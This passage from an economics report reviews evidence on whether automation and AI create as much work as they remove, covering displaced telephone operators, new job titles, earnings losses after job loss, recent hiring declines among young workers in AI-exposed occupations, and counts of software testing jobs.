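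Their comparison of 84 industries is more relevant to the question. They measured each industry's exposure to automation by matching patents from the 1980s to the occupations it employed. By 1982, in industries with clearly above-average exposure (one standard deviation above the mean), employment at older firms was lower than in the average industry by about 5% of the industry's 1978 workforce. New firms had made up less than 1%, too little to distinguish from zero.

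By 1998 the shortfall at older firms was about 9% and the extra employment at new firms about 6%, so new firms had replaced a little under two-thirds of the loss. The margin of error is so wide that the true share could be anywhere from none to more than all of it. The early loss is much better established than the later recovery, and a recovery in the 1990s would have come too late for the people who lost their jobs in 1982.

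### Why a large share does not prove that new titles offset losses

New titles can account for a large share of employment because new work grew or because old work shrank, so a large share does not prove that new work replaced the jobs that machines took. Suppose 100 people work in old titles, 60 of them lose their jobs, and 30 people find jobs in new titles. New titles then account for 30 of 70 jobs, or 43%, even though 30 fewer people are employed.

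Esposito and Zhang estimate that job titles the Census Bureau added between 1990 and 2018 employed the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time workers in 2018. That is 2.9 times the 11.1 million that shrinking occupations lost over those years. But total employment was growing, so an occupation could keep all its workers and still lose share. Measured against what each occupation would have employed if it had grown in line with the total, the losses come to 29.6 million and the ratio falls to 1.09.

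They call the 1.09 an accounting comparison, not a causal estimate. Occupations shrink for reasons other than automation, such as foreign competition, and some people in new titles would have done similar work under an older name. The 32.4 million also comes from title counts. If it is too high by the same proportion as the estimate for titles since 1970, the true number is about 18 million, which is more than the 11.1 million but well short of the 29.6 million. Whether new titles seem to have covered the losses therefore depends on how one counts both the new jobs and the losses.

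New job titles also tend to appear where employment is already growing. *New Frontiers* found this both for 1940 to 1980 and for 1980 to 2018. The Microeconomic Insights article on the research reports that new titles emerged more slowly in occupations where demand was falling, for example because of competition from Chinese imports. Workers in shrinking occupations, who most need new work, are therefore likely to see less of it in their own occupations.

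A lot of new work can appear while workers as a group still lose more work than they gain, as happened after 1987. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry accounts, automation displaced workers at twice the rate that new tasks reinstated them between 1987 and 2017. Over much of the same period, the Census Bureau was adding job titles that, by the estimate from title counts, accounted for a tenth of American employment in 2018.

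## Did displaced workers get the new jobs?

An economy can create as many jobs as it loses even if no displaced worker gets one. If a bank closes an office of 100 clerks while a software company in another city hires 100 graduates, total employment stays the same, but the clerks are still out of work. Counts of new job titles don't show who got the jobs, because they don't record what people did before. To find out, researchers have to follow individual workers for years. One of the fullest attempts concerns the telephone operators whom AT&T began to replace in the 1920s.

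### What happened to the telephone operators

In 1920 most Americans who made a phone call needed an operator to connect it by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Nearly all the operators were white women, most of them under 26, and AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. Few stayed long. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) cites company memos that put turnover at up to 40% a year, and estimates that about 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

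Mechanical switching gave callers a dial and let equipment at the exchange make the connection. Preparing a city took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes. Similar places changed over at different times, partly because AT&T's regional companies made their own decisions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's records and thousands of newspaper reports to date the changeover in 261 cities of up to 100,000 people. They compared these with nearly 2,600 other cities that had not changed over by 1940.

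The number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50% to 80%. That figure applies only to young operators, though writers on automation often quote it for all operators. Nationally, the telephone industry had more operators in 1940 (153,000) than in 1920 (135,000), because the network had grown and companies still needed people for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. That work was more complex, so companies gave it to experienced staff, and they largely stopped hiring beginners. The share of the industry's operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 69% in 1920 to 28% in 1940.

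The women who already had the job were hard to follow because many married and changed their names between censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,500 operators for ten years using FamilySearch, a genealogy website whose users had linked their ancestors' records. They matched most of these operators with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood. The table gives their estimates of how much a changeover changed an operator's position ten years later.

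| Age at first census | Still an operator ten years later, if the city did not change over | Effect of a changeover on still being an operator | Effect on having any job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | about 17% | −5 points | −3 points (uncertain) |
| 21–25 | about 25% | −8 points | −3 points (uncertain) |
| 26 and over | about 40% | −12 points | −7 points |

Most of the younger women would have left the job anyway, so they had less to lose. Many women aged 26 and over had made a career of it. Of the women in this age group whom the machines pushed out of the occupation, more than half had no paid job ten years later.

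Operators who kept working were 11 percentage points more likely than their peers to have changed occupation or industry. Their occupations typically paid about 5% less than they could have expected without the changeover. That figure probably understates some losses. The census did not record wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross compared the typical pay of occupations and could not tell when a woman took a worse-paid job with the same title.

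Very few of the operators found other work in the telephone industry. A changeover made them only about one percentage point more likely to have a different job there. The new equipment created jobs for technicians to maintain it, but those jobs went mostly to men rather than to the displaced operators.

A 1933 US Women's Bureau report, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, covers the first year after a changeover. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had jobs elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices and seven at private switchboards. That leaves 27, about a third, with neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and now earned less. These women had more help than most, because the telephone companies had asked local businesses to find places for them.

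### The young women who came later

Girls who were still at school when their city changed over could no longer expect to become operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found that they were as likely to have jobs as the girls before them, and no more likely to be married or still studying.

The jobs were different, though. Among young women in work, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Secretarial work paid about as well as operating a switchboard, but restaurant work paid less. Women aged 21 to 25 moved into both in similar numbers, and the typical pay of their occupations hardly changed. For those aged 16 to 20, the main alternative was restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

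Most of the extra secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed any before. Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers such as doctors and lawyers had wanted clerical staff but could not compete with the telephone company for them. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory that automation frees up labour, which encourages employers to find new uses for it. Cheaper or faster calls probably don't explain the new jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their charges after a changeover to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

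The evidence that employment held up is fairly weak. The lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.7% of all young women in the group, and the estimate is so imprecise that it barely rules out a fall in employment of that size. The wage estimates are even less precise and can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction. The evidence that particular occupations grew is stronger. If the young women had spread across other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, restaurant work would have gained less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than it did gain.

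Recovery also depended on the local economy. In the cities hit hardest at the start of the Great Depression, employment among young women fell after a changeover. The operators' successors may therefore have done well partly because office work was already growing quickly and most cities had employers ready to hire.

### Who holds new work

The operators are one occupation, and their successors mostly moved into kinds of work that already existed. The best evidence on new work in general comes from the survey answers that Autor and colleagues used to count people in job titles added since 1970. Education makes the clearest difference. On average, 18.3% of workers held a new title, and workers with a bachelor's degree were about five percentage points more likely to hold one than workers who had only finished high school, partly because graduates enter occupations with more new titles. Among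 people in the same occupation, industry and county, workers with an advanced degree were still 2.9 points more likely to hold one than high-school graduates.

The age difference is much smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Within the same occupation, industry and county, workers under 30 were the most likely to hold new titles, but workers aged 55 to 64 were only 0.8 percentage points behind. Without adjusting for those three factors, workers under 30 were slightly less likely than either older group to do new work.

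The survey does not show that older workers found it easy to enter new work, because it counts anyone whose job title is new since 1970. A database administrator aged 60 may have started at 30 and stayed. The 1950 census is a better test, because the titles it counted as new were at most 20 years old. That year, 7.2% of workers held new titles, and people aged 55 to 64 were a full percentage point less likely to do so than people under 30.

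Autor and colleagues also used their linked 1940 and 1950 records to see who moved into new work. Of people in long-established titles in 1940, 7.2% held a new title ten years later, compared with 19.0% of those who already held a new title in 1940. Some of the second group had kept the same job, but others had moved from one new kind of work to a newer one. People with experience of new work seem to have an advantage when the next kind appears, and workers from old, shrinking occupations by definition lack that experience. The comparison leaves out everyone without a job in 1950, so it misses the displaced workers who did worst.

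The kind of new work open to people without a degree has changed. In the 1940s, factory and office jobs made up more than 40% of the new work done by people with less than four years of college. In the recent surveys their share was less than 25%, and health and personal services together had overtaken them. In a summary of the research, Autor and colleagues note that these service jobs tend to pay less and be less specialised than the earlier factory and office work. An office clerk without a degree who moves into new work today may therefore become a care worker, which counts as absorption in the statistics but probably means a pay cut.

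### When new work went to local people

The wartime factories show that existing workers can share in new work when demand arrives where they live. To check whether newcomers had taken all the extra new work in the counties where the US government financed plants during the Second World War, Autor and colleagues followed four million people who had jobs in both 1940 and 1950.

People who had worked in the counties that received plants were 0.4 percentage points more likely than similar workers elsewhere to hold a job with a new title in 1950, an increase of about 7% on the average of 5.7%. The extra new work in those counties as a whole was almost the same, at 0.35 points, which suggests that much of it went to people already there.

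This is encouraging, but the evidence covers employed people in a war economy that was short of labour, and the comparison doesn't show whether any of them had lost a job to a machine. The plants also made mostly physical goods, which tied the work to a place, whereas a company can hire people to evaluate AI systems almost anywhere.

### What job loss costs when the occupation has changed

Displaced workers usually find work eventually, but their pay often suffers lasting damage. In *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, Woodbury and colleagues (2020) used linked records of employers and employees to study people who lost jobs in the Great Recession, which began in late 2007. Most of the long-term loss in earnings came from lower hourly wages, which fell when people lost their jobs and recovered slowly if at all. Losing an employer that paid everyone well explained only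 11% of the lost earnings. The researchers think the main causes were that workers' skills were of little use elsewhere, or that they had lost jobs that suited them unusually well.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, asked how much of such losses comes from technology. They used job advertisements to measure how far employers' demands for computer and software skills rose in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They combined this with a government survey of displaced workers, meaning people who lost a job through no fault of their own. The survey records these workers' occupations and earnings before and after they lost their jobs.

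Among displaced workers, those from the occupations whose software requirements had risen fastest lost the most earnings. Overall, Braxton and Taska attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

Employers in a displaced worker's old occupation keep creating jobs, but the new jobs require skills the worker never needed. The worker moves to an occupation where the old skills are still good enough, but which pays less. An occupation can therefore grow, and its employers can even report a skills shortage, while the workers it shed earn less elsewhere.

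The study compares occupations, and those that adopted software quickly may have differed in other ways that hurt displaced workers, such as exposure to foreign competition. But *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from different data. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks and followed individual workers through US administrative records. Technologies that replaced labour predicted lower earnings growth and more job losses for workers of all kinds. Technologies that made workers more productive raised employment and total pay in the occupations they affected, but older or highly paid workers already in those occupations still tended to lose out.

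Their second result suggests a risk for testers and programmers. AI might create more software testing jobs and still reduce the pay of experienced testers who were valued for methods that AI has made obsolete.

A Goldman Sachs study that followed more than 20,000 Americans over four decades also found that workers displaced by technology took longer to find a new job than people who lost jobs for other reasons, according to *When Tech Replaces Jobs the Fallout Can Last Years*, the CHRO Association's summary for heads of human resources. Their pay also fell by over three percentage points more. Over the following decade, their earnings grew more slowly than those of people who had never lost a job.

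### Could workers retrain for the AI economy?

If missing skills cause much of the loss, retraining is the obvious remedy, and Braxton and Taska suggest that government might encourage people to retrain while they are unemployed. Their evidence shows that lacking skills costs workers money, but not whether a course can teach those skills or whether an employer will then hire the person.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) gives a more optimistic account, in which people learn mostly by working. In its model of the US labour market, each worker has five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal) and chooses an occupation by weighing its pay, what it would teach and the cost of switching to it. People gain skills by doing tasks slightly too hard for them. Althoff and Reichardt used a survey that has followed a group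 of Americans since 1979 to estimate how quickly people learn.

In this model, AI can take over a task, make people faster at it, or simplify it so that someone with less skill can do it well. Simplification is the most directly relevant to displaced workers because it lets people compete for jobs they could not have done before. For example, a person who writes poorly might be able to handle correspondence with the help of AI.

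In the middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the gap between high and low earners narrows. Current workers gain the equivalent of a permanent pay rise of 15% to 45%, after subtracting the costs of changing occupation. The results vary most among workers aged 53 to 64. Some have skills that the AI economy needs, while others have spent decades in the wrong occupation and have little time left to benefit from a change.

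These gains depend on workers losing little output to the time, training and reorganisation needed to put AI to work. Current patterns of use imply that the loss is about a quarter of a worker's output. When Althoff and Reichardt include it, the rise in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%.

A bigger limitation here is that the model has no unemployment. Anyone who leaves one occupation immediately starts another, at a wage that reflects what they can produce. The paper acknowledges that it ignores the periods without work that such a large movement between occupations might cause. In the model, a 45-year-old operator would have moved straight into a job as a typist, whereas the real operators over 25 were seven percentage points less likely to have a job ten years later. The results are better evidence of where displaced workers could be useful than of whether employers will hire them.

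The model also leaves out new kinds of work, because nobody can yet measure what skills those will need. In the model, displaced workers move between existing occupations, away from office administration and towards fields such as construction and manufacturing. Some may be able to move into testing and evaluation if AI tools make that work easier to learn. But the model predicts that pay in the occupations that gain the most workers will often fall relative to pay elsewhere, because more people can do the work.

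### Does it matter, if the next generation adjusts?

One could still argue that this matters little in the long run, because older workers retire, young people choose different careers, and the labour market adjusts even if no clerk becomes an AI evaluator. Feigenbaum and Gross's findings partly support this view, since most of the young women who would have become operators did something else instead.

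This is a good answer to the fear that automation will leave ever more people permanently unemployed. How well it works depends on how fast jobs disappear compared with how fast people leave them. If careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age, about a quarter will retire in ten years. An employer that needs a quarter fewer people by then can stop recruiting. One that needs half as many must also lose another quarter of its original workforce through resignations or dismissals.

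By this measure the operators were an unusually easy case. With turnover of 40% a year, half of them would have left within 18 months anyway. AT&T also took almost 60 years to convert its whole network to dial service, and only 32% of its telephones had dials by 1930. Even so, the women who had stayed long enough to have a career suffered. In occupations such as accounting or insurance administration, where many people stay for decades, turnover would offset fewer of the job losses. AI could also spread faster than the dial telephone did.

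When adjustment does happen through hiring, it hurts young applicants, who find fewer jobs in their chosen field but have time to change direction. A person displaced at 50 may have 15 years of work left, which is too long to wait for retirement but leaves limited time to recover the cost of retraining.

These invented figures show how much a displaced worker's age matters when deciding whether to retrain. Suppose the worker can either take a job paying $45,000 a year now or train unpaid for two years and then earn $60,000 a year. Training costs $90,000 in lost wages, which the higher salary makes up after six years in the new job. The table compares total earnings up to age 65, leaving out fees, tax and interest.

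| Age when training starts | Gain or loss from retraining | The same, if finding the first job takes an extra year without pay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | +$480,000 | +$420,000 |
| 50 | +$105,000 | +$45,000 |
| 58 | −$15,000 | −$75,000 |

Retraining at 50 can pay off, but only if an employer hires the worker promptly and the higher wage lasts. Both are uncertain in a new occupation, because employers may prefer younger applicants and the extra pay for new job titles seems to shrink as more people learn the work. If retraining fails, a 50-year-old would lose two years' wages and have much less time than a younger worker to earn them back.

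People that age probably have the best prospects in new work close to what they already do, which an experienced software tester or accountant could learn without giving up two years' pay. A clerk who first had to learn to program would face losses closer to those in the table, and might reasonably choose the $45,000 job.

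## Has AI so far created more work than it has removed?

Employment in the United States has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Destroy Jobs* (2026), unemployment was 4.1% in August 2026, lower than in nearly nine out of ten months of the past fifty years. Job growth in the rest of the economy has therefore made up for any work AI has removed, but this does not show that AI created those jobs, because employment would also have changed without it. To estimate AI's effect, economists compare occupations, firms or places that it affects more with those it affects less.

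### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest losses are among people starting out in office work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks full-time staff at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

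Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

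Part of the 19% gap may come from people choosing different jobs. If ten young people become care workers instead of customer service agents, employment falls by ten in one group and rises by ten in the other, so the gap widens although nobody is out of work. But such moves did not fully offset the decline, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2%, while employment across all ages grew by about 6%. This 8-point difference is a better guide to lost work than the 19%, though AI is only one of its possible causes.

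Employers reduced their young staff by hiring fewer young workers. Young workers also left their jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure.

One reason to suspect AI is that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations where people more often have AI do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with usage data from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They found that growth was about 10 percentage points lower where this kind of use was one standard deviation higher. Using Claude for help with a task was not associated with lower employment for young workers, and it was associated with slightly higher employment for workers over 40. Autor and colleagues found a similar split between automation and augmentation in a century of patents.

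The biggest doubt concerns education. Without adjustments, young workers' employment grew about 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, and the estimate is then too imprecise to rule out zero. A general slump in graduate hiring would produce this result, but so might AI, because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Adjusting for education could therefore remove part of AI's effect. The researchers also found a similar gap among jobs that do not require a degree, which a graduate slump would not explain.

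The sample contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole, and national surveys show a smaller gap in the same direction. The sample also leaves out firms that started after January 2021, where new work might appear. The researchers found the same pattern when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but warn that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses.

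### Fewer openings, steady headcounts

In France, too, employers have cut hiring more than jobs. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared hiring in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and financial analysts, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, which reports these figures, puts the drop in the exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires a year.

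Young people also left permanent jobs less often, so this does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs each year. Departures fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Consider a hypothetical company with 100 young employees that used to lose 30 and hire 30 every year. After falls of this size, it would lose about 23 and hire about 22. Its headcount would drop by only one or two a year, but young applicants would find eight fewer openings. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Hiring and departures may also affect each other, since people are less likely to leave a job when other employers have stopped hiring.

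Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a similar decline in Sweden, especially among software developers and customer service staff, and attributes part of it to generative AI. In Canada, employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations with and without exposure to AI, but generally more slowly for younger and less educated employees.

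Insee (2026), the French statistics office, found that computer programming employment had begun to fall over the previous two years in both France and the United States, while the value of the industry's output was rising. The cuts seem to have affected mainly young entrants. Weaker demand for software would have reduced output too, so the decline in jobs looks like displacement by AI, though programming is a small part of the economy.

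The Economist is more optimistic about young people's prospects, Tech Times UK reports, because the gap between youth unemployment and the overall rate is close to its lowest in decades. The payroll records don't necessarily contradict this, because young people who would have become programmers may be finding other work, as young women did in the 1920s and 1930s after the telephone company stopped hiring beginners. Unemployment figures also leave out people who stay in education or stop looking for a job, and they don't show whether the other work pays as well.

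### Firms and industries as a whole

Studies of whole firms and industries have mostly found no effect of AI on jobs. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Liu and Webber (2026) combined job advertisements from the data company Lightcast with a Census Bureau survey of firms' use of AI. Firms and industries that used AI more had not reduced their advertisements. Liu and Webber concluded that AI was not even modestly responsible for the national slowdown in job advertisements after the pandemic recovery.

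Their result concerns the total number of advertisements, which doesn't change if a company stops advertising for junior programmers and advertises the same number of sales jobs instead. Liu and Webber say that gains in other occupations have so far offset any large loss in particular ones. Advertisements also don't always lead to hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs that they have little intention of filling.

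A Danish study that Esposito and Zhang cite used administrative records and found no effect on earnings or hours two years after workers began using AI, ruling out effects larger than 2%. But the American losses are small enough to fall within that limit. The exposed occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25, so an 11% fall there comes to about 6% of that age group's jobs. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so the loss is under 0.7% of all jobs over three and a half years, which a study of total employment could easily miss.

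Firms' expectations are mixed. About 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years (Genre and Parpais). Among euro-area manufacturing and services firms, the Banque de France (2026) found that those using AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. These results are compatible, because growing firms may be more likely to invest in AI, and they may grow by taking customers from competitors that then cut staff. Faster hiring at firms that use AI is therefore weak evidence that AI creates jobs overall.

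### New skills, AI skills and local jobs

One way to include the competitors' losses is to compare whole localities. In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a staff paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared US commuting zones, areas within which people both live and work, between 2013 and 2023. They studied demand for new skills, meaning those that employers barely mentioned in job advertisements in the early 2010s. More than half of these are computing skills, and AI skills are a growing share. To separate cause from effect, they predicted each area's demand for new skills from its mix of occupations in 2000 and from the skills employers in California and the United Kingdom were already asking for in 2013.

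An extra percentage point in the share of job advertisements asking for a new skill raised local employment by 1.3%. The share rose by 3.3 points over the decade, which implies an employment gain of about 4.3%. Managers, engineers and other high-skilled workers gained most. Low-skilled workers also gained, probably because better-paid neighbours bought more services. Middle-skilled office and factory workers saw no significant benefit.

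These gains would be smaller in a national count. The estimated effect on population was 5.3%, slightly larger than the effect on employment, so many of the extra jobs may have gone to people who moved in, and the places they left may have lost jobs. In Germany, new skills raised local wages between 2019 and 2023 but had no significant effect on employment overall. Employment fell in the regions where the fewest workers had retrained.

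When Jaumotte and colleagues looked at AI skills alone, they found no gain in overall local employment. They also found losses in occupations that AI affects strongly and is more likely to replace than support, which account for about 30% of all jobs. Five years after AI skills appeared, employment in these occupations was 6.3% lower for each extra percentage point of demand for AI skills. Demand actually rose by 0.57 points, which implies a loss of about 3.6% of jobs in these occupations, or roughly 1% of all jobs in an area. Employment did not change significantly in strongly affected occupations where AI is more likely to support the worker.

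The paper came out in January 2026, so its five-year results must come from places where employers were asking for AI skills by about 2020, before ChatGPT. Those results reflect an earlier generation of AI, and the effect of current systems could be larger or smaller. The method also compares places, so it would miss jobs that AI created equally everywhere. Even so, AI skills have not so far increased local employment, unlike the other new skills in the study.

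### The million new jobs

The most optimistic estimate comes from The Economist. According to Tech Times UK, the magazine associates the AI boom with about a million new American jobs and attributes about 200,000 layoffs since mid-2023 to AI, or about five jobs created for every one removed.

The million includes jobs in building data centres as well as in developing and using AI. The bank Goldman Sachs estimates that annual spending on chips, servers, buildings and power for AI is about $500 billion higher than in 2022. The Economist found that, since 2023, employment in five data-centre industries had risen by about 320,000 more than its earlier trend implied, though upgrades to the electricity grid explain part of that. Electricians and equipment installers have gained well-paid jobs. But many of these jobs last only as long as the spending does, and an office worker who has lost a job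 to AI would need to learn a new trade to get one.

The white-collar part is harder to estimate. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, estimates that AI-specific roles make up about 1% of professional positions, or roughly a million jobs. Some of those jobs existed before ChatGPT. Revelio Labs, which tracks online career profiles, found that headcount in AI-related roles grew by 19% between November 2022 and August 2026, according to Esposito and Zhang. At that growth rate, only about 160,000 of Levanon's million jobs would be new. This is a rough check, because the two organisations may define AI roles differently, but it suggests that AI specialists, including people who test and evaluate AI, account for much less than a million new jobs.

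But the figure of 200,000 layoffs is too low a measure of the work AI has removed, because it leaves out people employers never hired. The ADP records allow a rough estimate of how many there might be. If employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had grown by 6%, like the whole sample, it would be about 8% higher. This age group is less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is less than 0.8% of all jobs, or up to 1.3 million jobs in a workforce of about 160 million.

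This shortfall is an upper limit for one age group, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to AI, because the sample is not representative and employers might have hired fewer young people anyway. But if AI caused even a quarter of the shortfall, total job losses from AI would be more than double the 200,000. If AI caused most of the shortfall, the losses would exceed the million new jobs. The new jobs have probably outnumbered the layoffs, but it is unclear whether they outnumber the layoffs and missing hires combined.

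The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) also concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest. By October 2026, 24% of US employers were using AI in some part of their business.

### Why losses may show before gains

Esposito and Zhang give a reason to expect early figures to look worse than later ones. A software company that already has customers can use AI to answer their questions with fewer staff hours almost immediately. Selling more of its now cheaper product takes longer because the company has to find buyers. A new company has to develop a product and test the market before it hires many people. If AI cuts the hours needed for each sale by 5%, the established company must sell a little over 5% more before its total hours recover.

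They built a model of this process and simulated a 50% improvement in the efficiency of AI computing, along with a 25% cut in the effort needed to start a new project. The table shows how hired hours change across the economy.

| How the efficiency gain arrives | How existing products expand | Largest fall in hours | Hours recover after | Hours after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Immediately | 0.07% | 4.1 years | +0.27% |
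| All at once | Gradually | 4.58% | 3.0 years | +0.32% |
| Over seven years | Gradually | 0.23% | 6.8 years | +0.32% |

If existing products expand gradually, their sales get halfway to their new level in about three and a half years. If they could not expand and only new products added work, hours would take about 11 years to recover from a sudden gain.

The quick recovery in the second row depends on a large fall in wages. Real wages drop by 9.2% at the start, which makes workers cheaper and encourages firms to expand. The model has no unemployment, because wages fall until everyone who wants to work at the going rate can do so. Where employers can't easily cut pay, the same shock would probably eliminate more jobs. In the third row wages barely fall, but hours take almost seven years to recover, which is nearly half of the working life left to someone displaced at 50.

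The final column depends on how people respond to becoming richer. If they take more of their gains as leisure than Esposito and Zhang's main case assumes, hours are still about 0.5% below their starting level after 15 years. Esposito and Zhang also assume the size of the AI improvement and that it happens only once. Real AI systems keep improving, and each improvement could start another fall in hours before the previous fall has ended.

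To compare the model with events, Esposito and Zhang used government data on 72 US industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces that existed before ChatGPT had lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, but they lost them no faster than in the preceding years, and new workplaces more than replaced those jobs. Industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average lost an extra 1.1 percentage points, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points fewer losses to 5 points more.

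This rules out very little. The second row does not describe what has happened, because a sudden 4.6% fall in national hours would have been obvious. The predicted fall in the third row is about a quarter of a percent, far too small for the industry comparison to detect. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that their model predicts no link with exposure, which is also what we would find if AI had no effect on employment. They suggest that the first visible difference should be in the hiring of newcomers to exposed occupations. The American and French hiring figures therefore favour some effect over none, unless something other than AI explains them.

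Statistics may also record losses sooner than gains. New work often starts with founders and freelancers, whom payroll data don't cover. The number of US businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls gained 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and no evidence shows that AI caused the increase. Esposito and Zhang also cite two studies in which new firms appeared 10% to 20% more often in industries where AI is most useful to founders. In another simulation, they assumed that new work takes one to three years on average to reach the statistics. The 0.23% fall in hours then appears in the statistics as a fall of 0.6% to 1.0%, and the recovery appears as late as the twelfth year.

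If they are right, today's data exaggerate the net loss. But a theory that predicts disappointing figures for a decade is hard to disprove during that decade, and people could use it to explain away a real shortage of new jobs. Hiring by the new firms is a better test. Up to early 2026, job gains at new workplaces were no larger in the industries most exposed to AI than in the rest.

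## How many testing and evaluation jobs are there?

Of the five kinds of testing and evaluation work, only software testing has its own category in US employment statistics. The best figures for the rest come from a British government study, a university research centre, and companies that sell training data or recruit staff. Some are counts of people and others of job advertisements, and they cover different countries and years, so adding them up would be meaningless.

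### Software testers

US statistics have an occupation called "software quality assurance analysts and testers". *Software Quality Assurance Analysts and Testers*, a page on the government careers website O*NET OnLine, lists QA analyst and automation tester among its job titles. Someone who tests AI systems could belong here, but a statistician might equally class that person as a software developer or a data scientist. The occupation's count doesn't separate AI testers from people who test ordinary programs.

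The usual figures, from O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, are 201,700 testers in 2024, a projected 221,900 in 2034, and about 14,000 openings a year. Growth of 20,200 over ten years is about 2,000 new jobs a year, so the other 12,000 or so openings replace testers who retire, leave work or change occupation. A displaced worker could take one of those openings, but filling it does not increase the number of jobs.

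In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lowered its projection of ten-year growth in tester jobs from 10% to 6%. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* puts the number of testers at 187,600 in 2025 and projects 198,200 in 2035, a gain of about 1,100 jobs a year. The 2035 projection is lower than the earlier BLS estimate for 2024.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' new figure for testers and developers combined is 106,100 openings a year, down from 129,200 in its previous edition. It gives no separate new figure for testers, but in the previous edition they had about a tenth of both the jobs and the openings. If that still holds, testers have roughly 10,000 openings a year.

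The estimated number of testers fell by 14,100, or 7%, between 2024 and 2025. Some of the drop may be noise in the estimates, and some testing may have moved into other jobs. The growth projected for software developers in BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) implies that there were about 1.69 million of them in 2024. The new figure for 2025 is 1.72 million, more than 20,000 higher. Employers may be asking developers to test their own work, or hiring testers under an engineer's title. But the totals would look the same if testers had lost their jobs and firms had hired developers for unrelated work.

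Even the size of the occupation is uncertain. Data USA's *Software quality assurance analysts and testers* puts it at 93,020 people in 2024, less than half the official BLS figure for the same year. Data USA, a website that presents public statistics, uses a Census Bureau household survey in which people describe their own jobs, while BLS gets its numbers mainly from employers. A QA engineer who writes "software engineer" on the survey would probably count as a developer there and as a tester in the BLS data. The BLS figure matches the projections better, but the gap is a reminder that job titles in this field are loose.

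The median tester earned $104,300 a year in May 2025, about twice the median for all US workers, and most testers worked full time. Employers typically want a bachelor's degree in computing or a related subject. Firms that design computer systems for others employ 30% of testers, finance and insurance firms employ 13%, and software publishers employ only 9%.

### How the official projections treat AI

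BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will progress at about its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. Total employment therefore follows from the size of the labour force, so the projections cannot show AI leaving large numbers of people without work.

If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the method would project more output and the same number of jobs. Uneven gains would shift jobs between industries, but BLS has no data to estimate those differences, so it leaves them out. BLS warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

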